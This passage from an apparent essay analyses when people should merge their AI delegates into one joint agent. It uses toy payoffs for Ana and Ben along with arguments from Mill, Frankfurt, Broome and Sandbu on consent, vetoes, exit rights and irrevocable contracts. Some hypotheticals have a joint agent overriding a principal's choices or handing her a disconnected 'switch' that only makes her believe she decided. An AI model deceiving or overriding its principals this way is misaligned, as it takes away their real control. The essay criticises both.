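In a second version of the experiment, only the joint agent would save money. If Ana asked for €4 in the first version, she should accept a merger that saves her €5 and refuse one that saves her €3. If she refuses both, she may care more about deciding for herself when the merger is real than her earlier answer suggested.

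The packages should include more than meals and concerts. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025), for instance, reports three experiments with 841 people on how they weigh control against good results in romantic and financial decisions.

Even then, the prices would be most informative about small, repeated decisions, such as what to buy and when to book, which people also seem readiest to give to a delegate. Because Ana likes both packages equally, little is at stake in who picks, and she might happily leave such choices to a joint agent but refuse to let it choose her home. For larger decisions, it is much harder to find two options that someone likes equally, and no ethics committee would let researchers take such decisions away from people permanently.

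## Can a merged agent respect the wish to decide for oneself?

One reply to Ana is that her wish to decide is just another preference. If a joint agent maximises a weighted sum of what its principals want, it can count her wish to choose her own holidays alongside her wish for sunny ones. If she cares enough about choosing, the agent will let her choose. On this view, nobody needs to refuse a merger to protect their wish to decide, because a well-designed merged agent already takes that wish into account.

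### Buying Ana's consent

Ana and Ben each get 4 with separate delegates and 6 after a merger, not counting any value they place on deciding for themselves. Suppose deciding is worth 3 to Ana and 0.5 to Ben. Suppose also that payoffs are transferable, like money, so Ben can give some of his to Ana, and that a unit is worth the same to both of them.

Keeping her delegate is then worth 4 + 3 = 7 to Ana, and merging is worth 6, so she refuses. Ben wants to merge because keeping his delegate is worth only 4.5 to him, and merging is worth 6. He would pay up to 1.5 for her agreement and she would accept anything above 1, so they can make a deal. If he pays 1.25, she ends up with 7.25 and he with 4.75, and both are better off than before.

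If deciding is worth 4 to Ana, she needs a payment of at least 2. Ben still won't pay more than 1.5, so there is no deal. In general, they can agree on a full merger only if their combined gain, which is 4 here, is larger than the total value they place on deciding for themselves. That total is 3.5 in the first case and 4.5 in the second.

These values are far higher than the average premium in the experiments, at which Ana would merge without being paid.

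The calculation assumes that Ben knows how much Ana cares about deciding. If she convinces him that it is worth 3.4 to her, he has to give her at least 1.4. If she claims 3.6, he refuses a deal that would have benefited them both. The problem continues after they merge, because a joint agent that leaves decisions to whoever values them most rewards people for exaggerating, and perhaps even for training themselves to care more. The agent might estimate how much Ana really values deciding from how she behaved before anyone proposed merging, but people rarely leave a clear record of what they would give up to decide.

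### Can a wish to decide explain anything?

Ana's refusal makes sense if deciding is worth 3 to her. A critic may object that we could defend any behaviour this way. If she refuses a merger that would bring her 6, we infer that deciding is worth more than 2. If she accepts a similar one that brings her 5, we can say that she cares less about deciding in that case.

The philosopher John Broome raised this problem using the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences seem to go in a circle. But Maurice thinks it is cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering, though not when he could have gone to Rome. If we treat these as two different options, the circle disappears. Broome worries that we can always split options like this, in which case the requirement that preferences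 be consistent rules out nothing.

His remedy is to distinguish two options only if they differ in a way that could justify preferring one of them. This would exclude the colour of the waiter's tie, but it doesn't help Ana much, because a sceptic denies that it matters who decides when the result is the same. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) argues that decision theory can't settle such disputes. The theory assumes that the description of a choice already contains everything relevant to the person, so it can't be used to judge whether the description is legitimate.

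Sandbu (2007), in *Valuing Processes*, gives a more useful answer. Building on Sen's work, he extends the standard theory of preference to people who care about how an outcome comes about. He finds that such people can still satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference if their preferences meet certain separability conditions. The axiom requires that someone who picks x when she could have had y never picks y when she could have had x. Preferences are separable, roughly, if what a person thinks of one feature of an option doesn't depend on its other features.

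In the simplest separable case, deciding adds 3 to whatever Ana gets. Her choices could show this assumption to be false. When her own delegate gets her 4, she should refuse a merger worth 6.9 and accept one worth 7.1. If the delegate improves and gets her 5, she should accept only a merger worth more than 8. If she then accepts 7.5, deciding isn't worth a steady 3 to her. So the charge of emptiness is fair only against somebody who adjusts the value of deciding after every choice instead of fixing it beforehand.

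Separability isn't always plausible, and Sandbu discusses when it is. The man who is fasting violates it, because he prefers going without food to eating bread if he could have had a full meal, but prefers the bread if he couldn't. For people like him, a joint agent can't just add a fixed bonus for choosing. It has to know how much they value each result under each way of reaching it, which is much harder to learn and makes it easier for a critic to object that the account could fit any preferences.

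*Valuing Processes* also argues that a process can have a kind of value that is neither instrumental nor intrinsic. The process has this value only because it serves to bring about results, but the value comes from something other than those results. Sandbu calls this dependent non-instrumental value and explains it by what the process symbolises or is evidence of.

Suppose the joint agent gives Ana a switch for choosing the colour of her wall, but the switch isn't connected to anything and the agent paints the wall the colour she would have picked. Most people who like choosing would feel cheated if they found out. Ana values the switch only if it works, so its value seems instrumental, but it can't lie in getting her the right colour, since she gets that either way. Perhaps a working switch matters to her because it shows that the wall is hers to paint. If so, the joint agent can't satisfy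 her wish to decide by making her believe she has decided, even if that belief makes her happy.

### A choice that the agent could take back

So the joint agent has to let Ana's choices settle some things. How hard this is depends on what she wants. If she wants to be asked, the agent can ask her. If she wants her answer to settle where she goes on holiday, the agent can book whatever she says. But she may want no joint agent to decide for her at all, and then all it can do is stay out of the decision.

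Even leaving the choice of holiday to Ana may not be enough. If the agent works out each year whether to let her choose, it is still deciding who chooses. She may feel as an adult would if her father gave her permission to pick her own clothes. In the case where deciding is worth 4 to her, separate delegates produce a total of 12.5 and a merger produces 12, so a joint agent that maximises the total should arguably never have existed, and the best it could do for its principals would be to hand everything back.

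Treating the wish to decide as a term in the agent's goal also makes Ana's authority depend on what Ben wants. Leaving her flat empty in August was worth 4 to her, so a joint agent overrode her once a stay there by Ben's cousin was worth 5 to Ben. If deciding about the flat herself is worth another 3 to her, the agent lets her decide, because 7 is more than 5. But if the cousin falls ill and the stay becomes worth 8 to Ben, the agent overrides her again, so her wish to decide only raises the threshold at which Ben's wishes override hers.

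But suppose the agent never takes a decision back. It can predict Ana perfectly and lets her choose for herself. It would step in if she were about to choose something other than what it wants, but in ten years this never happens. The case resembles a 1969 example of Harry Frankfurt's, in which a man called Black is ready to make another man do something but never has to, because the other man does it for his own reasons. Frankfurt concluded that the other man is fully responsible for what he does, although he couldn't have done otherwise.

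That seems right, and it means that Ana's choices over those ten years are her own. She weighed her options and chose, so she deserves the credit or blame. But it doesn't follow that the matters were hers to settle. A guest who likes every programme her host likes may pick what they watch every evening, but the host owns the television and can still overrule her. Under such an agent, someone who values the activity of choosing loses nothing, but someone who wants the last word, and not just a permission that another can withdraw, never has it.

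To give Ana the last word, the designers would have to make her authority over the flat a fixed constraint that the agent must obey whatever the totals are. Ana and Ben would then, in effect, have merged everything except decisions about the flat.

### Reserving some decisions

Merging everything except the decisions Ana wants to make herself may be the best arrangement for both her and Ben. Suppose Ana values deciding for herself only on a few matters, such as where she lives, and handing those over accounts for only 0.5 of the 2 she gains from merging. If she reserves them, she keeps the 4 she had before, gains 1.5 from the rest of the merger and gets 3 from deciding, for a total of 8.5. Assume Ben also loses 0.5 when her decisions are left out, and that he reserves none of his own.

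| Arrangement | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate delegates | 7 | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| Full merger | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Full merger, Ben pays Ana 1.25 | 7.25 | 4.75 | 12 |
| Merger with Ana's decisions reserved | 8.5 | 5.5 | 14 |

Ana does better than under either extreme, and Ben prefers this to separate delegates without any payment between them. This arrangement also works when deciding is worth 4 to her and no payment from Ben could have bought a full merger. She then gets 9.5, compared with 8 if she refuses. The rule is to reserve a decision if making it is worth more to her than their joint gain from coordinating it, which here means comparing 3 with 1.

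The drawback is that some good exchanges no longer happen automatically. The liberal paradox shows that two people who each control their own wall can end up with colours that both dislike. Ana can still trade a reserved decision with Ben, but one of them has to propose the exchange and they have to bargain over it, which the merger was supposed to make unnecessary. The joint agent also has to plan around choices it doesn't control. For example, it may book the roofers for the week Ana decides to invite her parents.

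The two kinds of decision would be harder to separate in practice than in the numerical example. Where Ana lives affects how far she drives, which affects Ben if they share a car. Someone has to decide whether moving house is a reserved decision, and if the joint agent does, Ana again needs its permission to choose. The agent could also leave a decision formally to her while controlling everything that bears on it. For example, she might be free to choose any holiday but unable to pay for one, because the agent manages the savings and has spent them on the roof. Reserved decisions therefore need their own budget, and probably an outside arbiter to settle which decisions are reserved.

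### Vetoes, exits and treaties

A veto is simpler to define than a reserved decision. The joint agent carries out what it proposes unless Ana objects. This protects her from plans she hates, but it only lets her keep things as they are. If the agent proposes painting her wall green, she can refuse, but she can't make it paint the wall blue instead.

A veto also brings back the bargaining that a merger is meant to end. Ana can threaten to block a plan worth 6 to each of them unless Ben agrees to something better for her, and he can do the same. Adding principals also makes it more likely that someone will block a proposal. If each principal independently vetoes a proposal 5% of the time, it survives about 60% of the time with ten principals and 0.6% of the time with a hundred. The Polish parliament of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries gave every deputy a veto, and single deputies repeatedly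 used it to wreck whole sessions. A veto limited to what happens to Ana's own property would do less damage, but it is close to a reserved decision.

A right to leave doesn't limit what a merged agent can coordinate until someone leaves. But many good plans give one person less at first and more later. Suppose the best plan gives Ana 2 and Ben 10 in the first year, then Ana 10 and Ben 2 in the second. Leaving aside the value of deciding for oneself, each gets 12 over the two years, compared with 8 from separate delegates (4 a year). If Ben can leave without penalty after the first year, he gets 10 + 4 = 14 and Ana gets 2 + 4 = 6. Ana can foresee this, so she won't agree to the plan.

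An exit fee solves the problem in this case. If whoever leaves early pays the other person a fee of 2, Ben gets 12 whether he stays or goes, so he gains nothing by leaving, and Ana gets at least 8 either way. But a much higher fee would become a way of keeping people in, and the fee is hard to set in advance for a merger that covers thousands of decisions. A right to leave is also worth little if Ana has no delegate to return to, or if the joint agent has spent her assets on things that nobody can divide.

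Treaties between separate delegates avoid most of these problems, because each principal keeps their own delegate. The delegates might agree to buy heating oil together, or to accept an arbiter's ruling about noise. If a treaty secured half the gain from merging, Ana would get 4 + 1 + 3 = 8, which is more than she gets from a full merger or from no cooperation. A treaty would have to secure more than three quarters of the gain to be better for her than the merger with reserved decisions.

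A treaty may well fall short of that, because it covers only what its drafters foresaw and somebody has to enforce it. But the better separate delegates become at making deals, the less Ana has to give up to keep deciding for herself.

### When everyone else has merged

So far Ana has been able to refuse to merge and keep the payoff of 4 that her delegate gets her. But other people's mergers may change that payoff. If most of the town's landlords, shops and employers share a joint agent that prefers to deal with its own members, her delegate will find fewer good offers. Suppose this cuts her payoff from refusing from 4 to 2, while joining still gives her 6.

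Before, she would refuse if deciding for herself was worth more than 2 to her, but now it has to be worth more than 4. At her value of 3, she gets 5 by staying out and 6 by joining, so she joins. Ben doesn't have to pay her to join, and she ends up with less than the 7 she had before anybody merged. She also has less bargaining power if she asks to reserve some decisions, because the members know how little she gets by refusing.

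Joining can spread, because the payoff for staying out falls as more people join. In a hypothetical town, the value people place on deciding for themselves is spread evenly between 0 and 4. Joining always gives a person 6, while the payoff for staying out falls steadily from 4 to 2 as the share who have joined rises from none to all.

1. At first, everybody who values deciding at less than 2 joins, which is half the town.
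2. The payoff outside is now 3, so those with values between 2 and 3 join as well. Three quarters of the town have merged.
3. The payoff outside falls to 2.5, which brings in those with values up to 3.5, and so on until practically everyone has joined.

Each person who joined did better by joining than by staying out at that point. But people now have an average of 6, the same as before the mergers began, when they had 4 plus an average of 2 from deciding for themselves. The half who cared least about deciding gained as much as the other half lost. The fact that everyone joined therefore doesn't prove that mergers make people better off.

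The result depends on the numbers. If the value of deciding for oneself is spread between 0 and 5, the process stops when two thirds of the town have joined. Mergers might not harm outsiders, since a joint agent could be a more reliable trading partner than many delegates that disagree with each other.

### Is it free to join under pressure?

Nobody forces Ana to join. She understands both options and picks the one she prefers. If her choice is unfree, it must be because of how the alternative became so bad.

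Mill discusses similar losses in *On Liberty*. Whoever wins a job or comes top in a competitive examination gains from the disappointment of others, but Mill thinks the losers have no right to society's protection from this kind of harm unless the winner used force, fraud or treachery. By this standard, Ana has no complaint against neighbours who merged for their own benefit and now have less need to trade with her.

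But Mill treats burdens imposed on purpose differently. He argues that taxing alcohol solely to make it harder to get differs from banning it only in degree: "Every increase of cost is a prohibition" for those who can't afford the higher price, and a penalty for those who can. He was writing about the state, and a joint agent isn't one. Still, if a joint agent offers outsiders worse terms to make them join, that is much closer to taxing their independence than to beating them in an examination.

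Mill's defence of free trade also leaves sellers free on the condition that buyers are equally free to go elsewhere. Once everyone else in town has merged, Ana has nowhere else to go. The joint agent then has the power of a monopoly, even if no member meant to pressure her.

Her consent shows that she prefers 6 to 5, so calling it worthless seems too strong. But saying that she simply chose to join seems too weak, because her consent doesn't show that she accepts the change that reduced her alternative from 7 to 5. The members can't use her signature to justify that change.

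### Giving up future choices for good

Some people would object to an irrevocable merger even if Ana joined under no pressure. The classic source of this objection is Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery, and Mill thought his reasons were "of far wider application".

He begins with why we leave people alone in their own affairs. A person's choice is evidence that what she chooses is desirable to her, or at least bearable, and she is usually the best judge of how to pursue her own good. Somebody who stays in a job she could quit keeps providing this evidence, but a slave doesn't, because he has to stay whether or not he can bear it. Similarly, if Ana were still in an irrevocable merger after twenty years, that would be no evidence of whether it suits her.

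This is a good reason for caution in any merger that people are likely to face. But it doesn't apply if Ana knows for certain that the results will always be at least as good, because we then don't need her continued consent as evidence. That leaves Mill's claim that someone who gives up his liberty defeats the purpose of letting him choose, which persuades only people who already think freedom has a purpose beyond good results. Fuchs (2001), in *Autonomy, slavery, and Mill's critique of paternalism*, reports the accusation that Mill, though officially a utilitarian, treats autonomy as the greatest intrinsic good. If the accusation is fair, Mill's argument assumes that deciding for oneself has intrinsic value and can't help to establish it.

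Gerald Dworkin read Mill differently. In a passage quoted by the philosopher Andrew Sneddon, he says the main reason to forbid the slavery contract is to preserve the person's liberty to make future choices. On this reading, a merger isn't wrong just because it is permanent. People who make permanent choices, such as having children, usually go on to make many other choices. A merger that reserved Ana's most important decisions and made her richer might even give her more options than before, but a merger that covered all her decisions would be the kind of contract Dworkin had in mind.

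Others think even slavery contracts should be legal. Kershnar (2003), in *A liberal argument for slavery*, argues that people can waive the right not to be enslaved, that agreeing to such a contract isn't necessarily involuntary or irrational, and that we should therefore respect the general presumption in favour of free contracts. He grants that allowing slavery contracts may not have good consequences. If he is right about slavery, an irrevocable merger should certainly be legal. But this concerns whether others may stop Ana from merging, and gives her no reason to merge.

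*On the Renting of Persons* takes the opposite position. It revives an old democratic and abolitionist argument that contracts to give up aspects of one's personhood are invalid even with consent, and concludes that ordinary employment is invalid too. Anyone who uses this argument against mergers has to accept that conclusion or distinguish employment from merging, most obviously by pointing out that an employee can quit.

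Frederick (2014) takes a middle position in *Voluntary Slavery*. He argues that people find out what kind of life suits them by trying it, much as scientists test hypotheses. Some may suspect that they would be happiest under somebody else's orders, including people who find making choices so distressing that even worse choices by someone else would be a relief. They can't find out without trying, but they could be wrong, or change later. Frederick therefore rejects lifelong slavery contracts but defends enforceable, renewable ones for a fixed term of up to, say, five years.

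Frederick rejects a right to leave at any time, because an owner can't enforce orders against a slave who may walk out. Ben has the same problem if Ana can leave whenever she dislikes a decision. A fixed term suits mergers quite well, whether or not one accepts his view of slavery. Ben can rely on the joint agent for five years, and at the end Ana decides again, knowing what the merger has been like. The agent has to give up plans that need more than five years to produce benefits, and each side may behave worse as the end approaches, unless both expect to renew.

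Mill took a somewhat similar view of ordinary agreements. He thought that people who make an agreement that concerns only themselves should be able to release each other from it, and that perhaps only agreements about money should leave no liberty at all to withdraw. A joint agent that ignores Ana and Ben even when both want to end the merger fails the first, milder condition. One that only manages their shared savings might fall under the exception for money.

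Mill also mentions Wilhelm von Humboldt, who thought that agreements involving personal services should bind people only for a limited time, and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage by saying so. Mill found this too simple, because someone who encourages others to plan around a promise owes them something, even if the law lets him break it. If Ben sold his car because the joint agent was going to let him share Ana's, she may leave when the term ends, but she should give him time to buy another.
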